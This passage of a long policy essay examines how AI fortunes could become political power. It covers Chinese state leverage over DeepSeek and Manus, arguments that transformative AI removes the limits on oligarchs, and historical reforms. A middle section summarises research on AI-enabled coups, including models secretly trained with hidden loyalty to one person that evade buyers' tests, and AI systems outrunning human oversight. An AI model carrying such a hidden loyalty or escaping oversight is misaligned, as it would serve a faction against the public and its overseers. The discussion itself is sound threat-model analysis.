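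DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the state a smaller privilege. Investors in the company's first outside funding round, in June 2026, had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes, and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that only the national AI fund was exempt from these terms. The fund invested 1 billion yuan for about 0.25 percent of the company, while Tencent, the owner of WeChat, invested ten times as much and got no vote.

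State investors supplied only 2 percent of that round. In October they supplied 27 percent of a second one, worth 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two large state-backed securities firms invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. Some may simply want a good return, and nobody has reported that they received voting rights. But Liang now has many more shareholders whose executives the party can appoint or dismiss.

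He needed the money partly for chips. While DeepSeek was raising it, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what buyers in most other countries pay. The price is high mainly because of American export limits, which Washington has relaxed for some chips in return for a share of the revenue.

Local governments also invest. Zhipu is based in Beijing, but in March 2025 it raised 1.8 billion yuan from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Such investors often want a company to open an office in their city. Founders can therefore make cities compete for their company, much as American companies do with states when choosing where to build a data centre.

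### Listings, chips, capital and travel

A founder's shares are hard to turn into cash before a listing, and the state controls when the company lists. Since March 2023, Chinese companies have had to file with the securities regulator before they list abroad, including in Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax completed this process and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The regulator can delay a company by asking more questions.

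Beijing also limits foreign chips, though Chinese AI companies want more of them. In September 2025 the cyberspace regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training runs kept failing, which delayed the release, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. Liang evidently had to try the government's preferred chips, but the government let him stop using them for training when they failed.

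Chinese AI companies are finding it harder to accept American capital. Washington limits investment in Chinese AI, and Gordon cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investors. Moonshot and ByteDance had both received warnings.

Oversight extends to founders' travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that Liang had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris. A month later, *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Officials fear that travellers could reveal secrets, take jobs abroad, or be arrested, as a Huawei executive was in Canada in 2018.

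### The founders and their fortunes

The Hurun Research Institute, which ranks China's rich, found that 160 of the 1,529 people on its 2026 list make their money mainly from AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Zhang Yiming came first with $100 billion, a record for the richest person in China. His fortune equals about a fifth of ByteDance's value, which Hurun puts at 3.3 trillion yuan. Liang came seventh with 280 billion yuan, or about $42 billion, according to 证券时报's *胡润百富榜* (2026), and three of his colleagues at DeepSeek also made the list.

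Liang is almost 50 percent richer than an Anthropic founder, although DeepSeek is worth far less than Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, explains that he funded the company with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside money until this year. In the June round, he supplied 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that the round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, so the other investors received only 7.5 percent of the company. Jiang adds that a state semiconductor fund had been expected to lead the round but did not.

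His fortune depends even more on forecasts than the American ones do. DeepSeek's sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by September, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Even at that rate, the June valuation was 59 times revenue, compared with about 35 times for Anthropic.

Estimates for the other founders are older and less reliable. China Daily put the fortune of Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, at 7.3 billion yuan in October 2025. By June 2026 investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion, several times its value at the end of 2025, so he is probably much richer now. The listings of Zhipu and MiniMax created two new billionaires, according to Semafor's *China surpasses US as world’s billionaire capital, report shows* (2026). The newsletter Asiabits gives Hurun's estimates for both, but another estimate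 from about the same time put the fortune of MiniMax's Yan Junjie at $7.2 billion, twice Hurun's figure. Both companies' shares have since fallen sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell.

| Founder and company | Estimated wealth | Ownership and state ties | Known constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | $42 billion (September 2026) | Liang has control; state investors supplied 19% of the money raised in 2026 | Pressure to use Huawei chips; limits on staff travel |
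| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | About $1 billion (October 2025) | Alibaba held about 36% in 2024 | A warning about American investment |
| Liu Debing, Zhipu | $1.2 billion (early 2026) | Began at Tsinghua University; several city funds invested | An American export blacklist |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | $3.6 billion (early 2026) | Alibaba and Tencent invested | Only the general rules, as far as is known |
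| Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, Manus | No reliable estimate | Tencent and venture capital firms | A travel ban and a cancelled sale |
| Zhang Yiming, ByteDance | $100 billion (September 2026) | The state has 1% and a board seat at the main Chinese subsidiary | Limits on chips and American capital |
| Jack Ma, Alibaba | $29.6 billion (January 2026) | The state has 1% of a media subsidiary | Lost the Ant listing and control of Ant |

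The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts* gives Forbes's estimate of Jack Ma's wealth. Ma lost a lot of power after 2020, but he is still richer than any Anthropic founder. The Chinese government let him keep his Alibaba shares, whereas Russia's government took most of Yukos from its owner.

Zhipu's position fits the spiral that Pearson and her colleagues describe. Its links to a state university and city funds helped it grow at home. In January 2025 the United States put it on an export blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. MiniMax has fewer such links, but it earned most of its revenue outside mainland China before it listed, so it would have more to lose if foreign governments treated it like Zhipu.

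### Manus tries to leave

Xiao Hong and his co-founders tried to avoid this problem by moving their company out of China. Their start-up, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports on a user's behalf. Manus ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it was not strictly a frontier AI firm. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company that spring, and the US Treasury reportedly began asking whether the deal broke American rules on investing in Chinese AI.

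In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Gordon suggests that being Singaporean could have made it easier for the company to raise American money and buy Nvidia's chips. At the end of December, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion and said it would close the remaining Chinese operations.

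China's Commerce Ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, called Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about the rules on foreign investment and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said he knew nothing about a ban. Their former employees kept working at Meta's office in Singapore, according to Quartz (2026).

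On 27 April the commission prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to cancel it. The order came from its office for reviewing the security of foreign investments, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The sale had closed four months earlier, and investors such as Tencent had already received their money.

Meta complied anyway, and in June it cut Manus off from its data while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). China had no power to seize Meta's property in the United States or Singapore, but Meta presumably did not want to risk its revenue from Chinese businesses that advertise to foreigners, which was about $18 billion in 2024, nine times the price of Manus.

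Manus's original investors then arranged to buy it back. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of a different plan, in which Manus would stay in Singapore, Tencent would be the largest buyer but hold only a minority, and Benchmark would not take part. On 1 September Manus became independent again with its founders in charge. *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (财新网, 2026), from the business news site Caixin, puts the price at $2 billion, the same as Meta had paid.

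This was a bargain for the buyers. Under Meta, Manus's annualized revenue had risen from $100 million to $400–500 million. Meta had paid 20 times revenue, and at that multiple the company would have been worth $8–10 billion. Manus may grow more slowly without Meta's customers, but Beijing's order probably transferred billions of dollars in value from an American company to a group of mostly Chinese investors. The founders kept their jobs. Beijing never publicly confirmed their travel ban, so it is hard to tell whether the ban has ended.

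Xiao and Ji had moved their company, their key staff and much of their money, but officials could still cancel the sale once the two founders were in Beijing. They may have gone because refusing would have meant never returning to China, or because they had relatives there. An American founder who wants to escape Washington's control loses money and chips. Xiao and Ji had solved most of those problems before they lost their freedom to travel.

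Gordon thinks Manus may not have been particularly strategic, and that officials acted because it was so obviously trying to stop being Chinese. If so, Beijing would probably respond much more harshly if DeepSeek or Moonshot tried to leave, since they train their own frontier models. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, drew the lesson that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). Other founders may conclude that they should start their companies elsewhere.

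### What founders get in return

Founders who stay can gain a lot. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them private companies had broad prospects. Liang was there, and so was Jack Ma, which businesspeople took as a sign that the campaign was over. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, did not appear in footage of the meeting, and Baidu lost about $2.4 billion in market value that day. By Fisman's method of looking at share prices, investors valued the president's favour highly, although Baidu's shares may also have fallen for other reasons.

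Practical help comes mostly from lower levels of government. Several cities give AI companies vouchers to spend on computing power, and some provinces reportedly subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers in 2025. At recent prices, that would buy only about 30 of the Nvidia servers DeepSeek wants, so vouchers help small start-ups more than frontier companies. State investors can put hundreds of billions of yuan into AI, which matters much more to a founder like Liang.

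Public bodies are also customers. Many local governments installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but the weights are free to download, so DeepSeek probably earned more prestige than money. Zhipu gains more directly because it sells customised systems that run on the buyer's own computers, which suits state companies and government offices.

Chinese founders face little foreign competition at home. This is partly because American companies would have to register their chatbots and censor the answers to operate there legally, and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve users in China. But Chinese companies undercut one another so heavily that several cut their prices by more than 90 percent in 2024.

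### Discipline or mutual dependence?

The case that China has disciplined its founders firmly enough to prevent capture starts with how quiet they are. Since Ma's speech, no founder of a leading Chinese AI company has publicly attacked the government. None could fund an opposition party or run a campaign like the one against California's wealth tax. In 2021 officials reportedly pressed Alibaba to sell its media holdings, including the *South China Morning Post*, because they disliked the company's influence over public opinion. Alibaba still owns the newspaper, but nobody expects the company to use it against the party as Gusinsky used NTV against the Russian government.

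However, founders can influence rules without opposing anyone in public. The first draft of the 2023 regulations, published that April, required AI output to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. Companies and legal scholars objected. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted services not offered to the public. Officials may have softened the rules to help China catch up with the United States, regardless of the companies' objections. Records of private meetings would help settle the question, but ministries don't publish them, and China has no equivalent of the American lobbying register.

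The rival reading is that the state and these companies need each other too much for officials to punish founders freely. China's economy grew 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and the property industry is so weak that no mainland developer is left among Hurun's richest 100. The government needs new sources of growth, and it can't buy the best American models or as many American chips as it wants. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese officials leave an industry alone while the leadership wants growth, compete to punish it once the leadership changes its mind, and relax again when the damage becomes obvious. The platform campaign fits this pattern well, which suggests that the current support for AI could also end suddenly.

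On the evidence so far, the government depends on the industry but not on any one founder. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance all make strong models, so losing one would still leave China with five. The government's dependence on the industry protects it from another campaign like the one in 2020, because that would weaken all six companies at once, but it does little to protect Moonshot's Yang Zhilin or MiniMax's Yan Junjie personally. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is the hardest to replace because of his company's reputation abroad, which may be why he could raise money on terms that gave most investors no votes.

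Other conditions favour the government more than they do in the United States. Chinese courts and prosecutors answer to the party, so a founder in Xiao's position has no judge who would block the government, as one blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Xi has had no term limit since 2018, so by Olson's reasoning he should prefer taxing companies to seizing them. The state did pay for its shares in DeepSeek when it could have taken them.

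Rithmire's concept of mutual alignment currently describes relations with the frontier companies fairly well, but founders must take more on trust than officials do. Officials can watch founders closely, restrict their travel and delay their stock market listings, while founders can only hope that officials continue to share their goals. State capture in the usual sense looks unlikely under these conditions. A less visible kind is possible, in which officials whose careers or investments depend on a company ignore its faults, and people outside the party could not easily detect it.

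Such firm control has drawbacks for China. Zhang Yiming stepped down as ByteDance's chief executive in 2021, aged 38, and several other founders of large technology companies left their posts around the same time. He said he preferred reading and thinking to managing people, which may well be true, but the timing suggests that being less visible had also become safer. He kept his shares and became the richest person in China without running a company.

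The effect on investment is harder to measure. A 2024 chart in the *Financial Times* showed the number of new Chinese start-ups falling from about 51,000 in 2018 to 1,200 in 2023. Critics noted that the database often adds companies only when they raise money, years after they are founded, so its counts for recent years are too low. Higher interest rates and American restrictions also drove foreign investors away. The Manus order may do damage that these figures would miss, because they don't count a company as Chinese if its founder incorporates it in Singapore from the start.

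## Whether transformative AI would remove the limits on past oligarchs

Oligarchs in earlier centuries needed workers to run their mines and customers to buy what they sold. They relied on soldiers and officials who protected their property but could demand a share of it or change sides. A rival or ruler might seize their fortune during their lifetime, and their children divided it when they died. Transformative AI, able to do most economically valuable work, could weaken all of these limits. Whether rich owners would gain from this is less clear, because AI could also make presidents and party leaders less dependent on workers, soldiers and officials.

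### Workers and taxpayers

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how governments might stop needing their citizens. They argue that states serve people partly because voters demand it and partly because states can't function without people's work, taxes and obedience. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had to build schools and extend political rights.

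If AI did most of the work, governments would collect most of their revenue from AI profits and would lose little revenue if their people were badly educated. Governments that kept people in jobs AI could do would fall behind those that automated, so even reluctant governments would automate. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring what voters wanted. Companies could spend their AI profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more people. Redistribution would help people pay their bills, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also give the state power over anyone who depended on its payments.

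Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies similar reasoning to the rich. He argues that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. Owners who no longer needed workers would want to undo reforms such as public education and would have no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as a catastrophe worth preparing for, even if unlikely.

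These arguments hold only if AI and robots can do nearly every job more cheaply than people. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, because when machines took over weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other tasks. If even one essential job, such as repairing power lines, still needed people, those workers could bargain hard.

The theory is also more about people losing control of AI than about oligarchs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may make decisions too quickly, and in too complicated a way, for anyone to supervise. A founder who let AI run the company because competitors did the same might keep the shares but lose control of what the company did. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair objection to a forecast that control would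 be lost permanently, since a long pause in progress would give voters time to react while governments still needed them.

### Soldiers and officials

In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator with obedient drones and robots would not face such refusals. Dictators now need a coalition of supporters to run the state and suppress uprisings, but AI could do both jobs. Someone outside the government might even build an automated force from scratch, the possibility that matters most for private fortunes.

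In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen. A coup normally needs some soldiers and officials to join it and most of the others to stand aside. A head of state could do without their cooperation by deploying AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. A developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and every army or agency that used the model would then be relying on a system with that hidden loyalty. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

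Building a secret loyalty into an AI requires access to the training process but no great fortune. A salaried chief executive or a few engineers could attempt it as easily as a billionaire, so AI might give more power to elites in Winters's sense than to oligarchs.

For any of this to work, the machines would have to fight and keep running without relying on mechanics, suppliers or commanders who could stop them. A secret loyalty would also have to go undetected in the buyer's tests, but the buyer can't be sure these will reveal everything a developer has trained into a model. The appeals court's worry about future versions of Claude was a mild form of this problem.

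*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Software has no sense of honour or sacrifice, and outsiders can hack it remotely. A ruler who replaced 100,000 soldiers with machines would no longer fear a mutiny, but one successful intrusion could turn the whole force against him. This is a serious risk, since AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026. An intrusion might shorten a dictator's rule, but the intruder could be just as bad.

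### Customers

Owners who no longer need employees may still need someone to buy their products. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a country where owners make policy and AI eliminates the skilled middle class. In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities.

Suppose each good sells for $1 and costs its owner 50 cents to make, and AI has left everyone with an income of $10. People can then buy only the first ten goods. The maker of the fifth good has kept all its customers and saved the salaries of skilled staff, while the maker of the twelfth has no customers. If the government taxed profits at 33 percent and shared out the money, everyone would have $12 and could buy the twelfth good. Its maker therefore wants that tax, but the maker of the fifth good wants no tax.

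Saint-Paul finds that when the owners lobby against one another, the makers of necessities can get redistribution set to zero, because they have more customers and so can offer politicians more. If the state can't collect enough tax to support a middle class, makers of luxuries may prefer to block AI and preserve skilled jobs. Some oligarchs may therefore want to protect ordinary people's incomes, but in this model they have less money to spend on politics than the makers of necessities.

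It is hard to say which group AI companies belong to, because they sell a lot to other businesses. Those businesses mostly depend on consumers, whose spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think much of the economy could eventually do without ordinary consumers. Owners and governments would buy energy, chips and robots from one another for their own projects, such as colonising Mars. But many businesses would lose most of their customers during that change, and the AI companies that supply them would suffer too.

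### AI income and oil income

Drago and Laine compare income from AI to income from oil. They think governments and companies look after people who make them money or can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by oil needs few workers to pump it and gains little from educating everyone else. Many such countries have ended up poor and badly governed, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI income to cause a worse "intelligence curse", because oil runs out and oil states still need people in their armies and ministries.

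Oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats like Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would worry a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

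Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the evidence and concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive and increases some kinds of corruption. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that earlier studies attributed to oil the effects of other differences between countries. They compare each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and find that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In many of the tests, countries became more democratic.

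In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data and found that the effect appeared around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profit rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it.

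Andersen and Ross have the better explanation because it fits both sets of results, though they admit they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. The size of the effect depends on the year they choose for the start of the change. If it began in 1980, a large increase in oil income (one standard deviation, or about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points.

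If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money strengthened rulers once governments took it from companies. American AI profits still go to companies, much as oil profits did in the 1950s, so the oil evidence gives little reason to expect oligarchs to win. But the oil companies were mostly foreign, whereas American AI founders can fund campaigns in their own country. Andersen and Ross also cite studies in which oil keeps autocracies in power but has no average effect on existing democracies. On that evidence, AI income is more likely to entrench China's party-state than to end American democracy.

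Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. AI companies' profits are still far too small to fund a government on that scale.

### Heirs and compounding

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated machines, each new one earned less and workers' wages rose. If robots could use the hammers themselves, returns would no longer fall in this way, and capital's share of national income, historically between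 20 and 40 percent, would approach 100 percent.

Inheritance would also become a weaker limit. Heirs often spend what they inherit, and new entrepreneurs overtake old families. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end once AI can found companies, because existing owners would own the AI. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending the money quickly. If four children inherited a fortune equally, each would still get a quarter, but a trust could keep all of it under one person's control.

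A simple calculation shows how fast a fortune could grow relative to national wealth. Suppose an owner has $1 trillion in a country with $200 trillion of wealth, or 0.5 percent of the total. If the fortune earns a return *r*, the owner saves a fraction *v* of that return, and national wealth grows at rate *g*, the owner's share is multiplied each year by (1 + *vr*) ÷ (1 + *g*). In the table, national wealth grows at the same rate as the economy, and the tax is a yearly charge on the whole fortune that doesn't affect growth.

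| Case | Return | Part of return saved | Economic growth | Share of national wealth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.06% |
| Ordinary growth, 2% tax | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.71% |
| Ordinary growth, 5% tax | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.38% |
| Profits fall after five years | 10%, then 4% | 90% | 5% | 0.49% |
| Owner first gives away 80% | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.21% |
| AI boom | 25% | 96% | 15% | 2.26% |
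| AI boom, 2% tax | 25% | 96% | 15% | 1.51% |

The fortune's share of national wealth depends on how much faster the fortune grows than the economy, so high returns concentrate wealth slowly if everyone else's wealth is also growing fast. In the boom, the fortune grows 74-fold, but its share rises to only about four and a half times its starting level. An annual tax of about 3.7 percent on the fortune would keep the share constant under ordinary growth, and the boom would require about 7.3 percent. To reach half of national wealth within 20 years, the fortune would need to outgrow national wealth by about 26 percent every year.

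The case of falling profits is optimistic for the owner because investors would mark down the stock as soon as they expected lower profits. If the price halved, the owner's final share would be about 0.25 percent. Today's AI fortunes have not grown through steady saving. An Anthropic founder's stake doubled in about six months because investors raised their forecasts. If the stock price already includes the expected profits of transformative AI, buyers will earn unusually high returns only if AI does better than they expect.

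Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates Trammell and Patel's claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from their claim that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. Even if both are true, workers need not become poorer. If national income rose from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, workers would earn 100 instead of 60. Owners' income would rise from 40 to 900, so their political resources would grow much more than workers'.

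### Who could still take the fortune?

These forecasts assume that somebody keeps enforcing the owners' property rights. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often rely on unstated assumptions. The assumption about property is a large one, because shares are worth nothing to a founder if the people or machines guarding the data centre obey somebody else.

Competition could shrink AI fortunes without anyone seizing them. If AI companies kept undercutting one another, customers would get most of the benefit, though businesses have so far paid a lot for models with only a short lead over their rivals. Even then, the owners of chips, robots and power plants might capture the profits the AI companies lost. People without wages would gain from low prices only if they had some other income.

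Voters could also tax the owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work. But California's voters recently rejected a tax on billionaires and banned new taxes on financial assets. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) thinks that unless AI provokes a backlash, it will do more damage because American wealth is already more concentrated than in the Gilded Age. The local votes against data centres suggest that a backlash has started.

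Taxing AI may become harder with time. Trammell and Patel consider an owner with equal investments in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the owner's capital as the other after around a decade at a return of 5 percent, but in less than a year at a return of 100 percent. American AI companies now depend on chips, sites and customers that are hard to leave behind, but that would matter less if robots could build data centres anywhere.

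Governments can also seize companies. Seizing a frontier AI company today would do a government little good because its researchers could resign. AI that could do the research would remove this protection, since the government could take the weights and data centres and keep improving the models without the founder or staff.

In Guriev and Sonin's model, a strong ruler needs the support of at least one oligarch and can rob only the rest. A ruler with an obedient automated army would not need any founder's support, so founders would be in a worse position than those oligarchs. Chinese founders have the most to fear, because no court can protect them from the party. A US president would first have to overcome the courts, Congress, and officers who can still refuse an illegal order.

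The companies could threaten the government too. Carvalho suggests that AI companies might become able to launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting a country off from their systems. This would be a far bigger threat than SpaceX's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea. A foreign government might have no good way to respond. The company's own government could send police to the data centre, unless the police depended on that company's AI.

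*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it has to explain why the available corrections would fail. The best explanation so far is that force could be automated. Elections and court rulings work because soldiers and officials carry them out, so if machines replaced them, voters could lose their power even if they kept the right to vote.

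### What had happened by December 2026

Some of the change is already visible, but most of it is still a forecast:

| Limit | What would remove it | Observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | AI and robots do nearly every job more cheaply | AI does much of the programming at leading AI companies, but most jobs still need people |
| Taxpayers | AI profits fund most of the state | People's taxes still fund most rich democracies |
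| Soldiers | Machines fight and repair themselves | AI analyses intelligence and guides some weapons, but every army needs people |
| Officials | AI applies the law without staff | Agencies use AI models, but officials run them |
| Customers | Owners trade mainly with one another | Consumers still buy most of what the American economy produces |
| Heirs | Trusts hold fortunes together and AI replaces new entrepreneurs | The founders of the leading AI companies are alive, and some have pledged to give most of their money away |
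| Rulers and rivals | Owners control force, or no ruler can reach them | Washington and Beijing have both punished AI companies |

The economic evidence is mixed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports that the computing power going into frontier models doubles every six months, yet calls AI's economic effects disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. It relies partly on studies from 2025, which may already understate what AI can do. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought the clearest sign of concentration was the proportion of the S&P 500 now made up by its ten largest companies, mostly AI companies. That figure reflects investors' expectations, so it could fall quickly, and it doesn't show that the companies' owners have escaped any of the limits on past oligarchs.

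AI has so far replaced programmers' work faster than that of mechanics, soldiers or police. If this continues, AI owners will become much richer while governments still depend on people who can vote, strike or refuse orders. The danger would be greatest if owners or rulers used that period to secure control of automated military and police forces before anyone else could object.

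## Ways to keep AI fortunes from becoming political power

Governments have taken political power away from rich families before, including families that had held it for generations. Washington Monthly compares several cases in which reformers used different methods. In Japan after 1945, for example, the American occupiers broke the families' control of companies. In the 1930s, Scandinavian reformers made owners bargain with unions. In the United States, reformers between 1870 and 1970 tried antitrust law, taxes and limits on campaign money.

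### Occupied Japan

Before World War II, families such as the Mitsui controlled Japanese conglomerates called zaibatsu. A family holding company owned a bank, mines, shipyards and factories through the same kind of pyramid that Morck and his colleagues described. On 8 October 1946, officials of a liquidation commission trucked away boxes of Mitsui and Mitsubishi securities under armed guard. The occupation authorities dissolved the holding companies, sold shares to the public and restricted people from sitting on several boards. They paid the families in bonds that nobody could sell for ten years, and inflation made the bonds nearly worthless. A one-time tax also took up to 90 percent of the largest fortunes, compared with the 5 percent that California's Proposition 40 would have taken.

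All this was possible because Japan had lost the war and the occupiers had no obligations to the families. The war had also greatly reduced income inequality already. The top 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 7 percent in 1945, before the commission had seized any stock.

The change in control lasted longer than the break-up of the companies. Once the Cold War began, the Americans wanted strong Japanese industry, and they reorganised fewer than 20 of the 325 companies they had listed for possible break-up. The Mitsui companies regrouped by buying small stakes in one another, as did the Mitsubishi companies. But hired managers ran them, and the families never regained their old position.

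### Scandinavia's bargains

In January 1933, Denmark's prime minister, Thorvald Stauning, negotiated a deal that devalued the currency, helped farmers and expanded social support. Sweden's Social Democrats made a similar bargain with the farmers' party that year, and Norway's Labour Party followed in 1935. In 1938 Swedish employers and unions agreed on rules for collective bargaining.

The Depression made owners more willing to negotiate, and unions and farmers' parties were strong enough that owners had to negotiate with them. The top 1 percent's share of income in the three countries fell from 10–14 percent around 1940 to 4–6 percent by 1980.

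But Sweden never took control away from its leading families. In the late 1990s the Wallenbergs controlled companies worth roughly 40 percent of the Stockholm stock exchange, partly through shares with extra votes. At Ericsson, the telephone company, one class of share carried a thousand times the votes of the other. Sweden later abolished its taxes on inheritance and wealth, but about two-thirds of its workers still belong to a union. The Swedish bargain suggests that a country can live with founder control if workers have enough power of their own, which they may not have if AI makes them unnecessary.

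### America after the Gilded Age

The richest 1 percent of Americans increased their share of the country's wealth from 28 percent in 1870 to nearly 40 percent in 1916. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, banned corporate donations to federal campaigns in 1907, and introduced a lasting income tax in 1913 and an estate tax in 1916. Journalists, farmers, unions and politicians from both parties pushed for these laws over decades. Some of the rich helped too, including the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who supported taxing estates.

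In the best-known antitrust case, the Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911. Rockefeller received shares in all of them and became richer than before as the shares rose, but he no longer had a single company that could dictate terms to railways and refiners.

High taxes on the rich came with the First World War and returned with the Depression and the Second World War. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued in 2016 that democracies impose high taxes on the rich mainly after mass wars, because voters think people who profited while others fought should pay more. If they are right, replacing soldiers with drones would remove the best argument for such taxes. But the United States was at peace when Congress passed the antitrust law and the first permanent income tax, so reform does not always require a catastrophe.

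Washington Monthly draws its lessons mostly from successes. It names Russia, Mexico and South Africa as failures without examining what went wrong there, so it is hard to know whether the successful countries did anything different or were just luckier.

### Limits on political spending

The simplest proposal is to cap what one person can give. A $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs would have reduced Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million to $10,000. Maine voters approved such a limit in 2024 by about three to one. A federal judge blocked it in 2025, and its supporters appealed, hoping to take the question to the Supreme Court.

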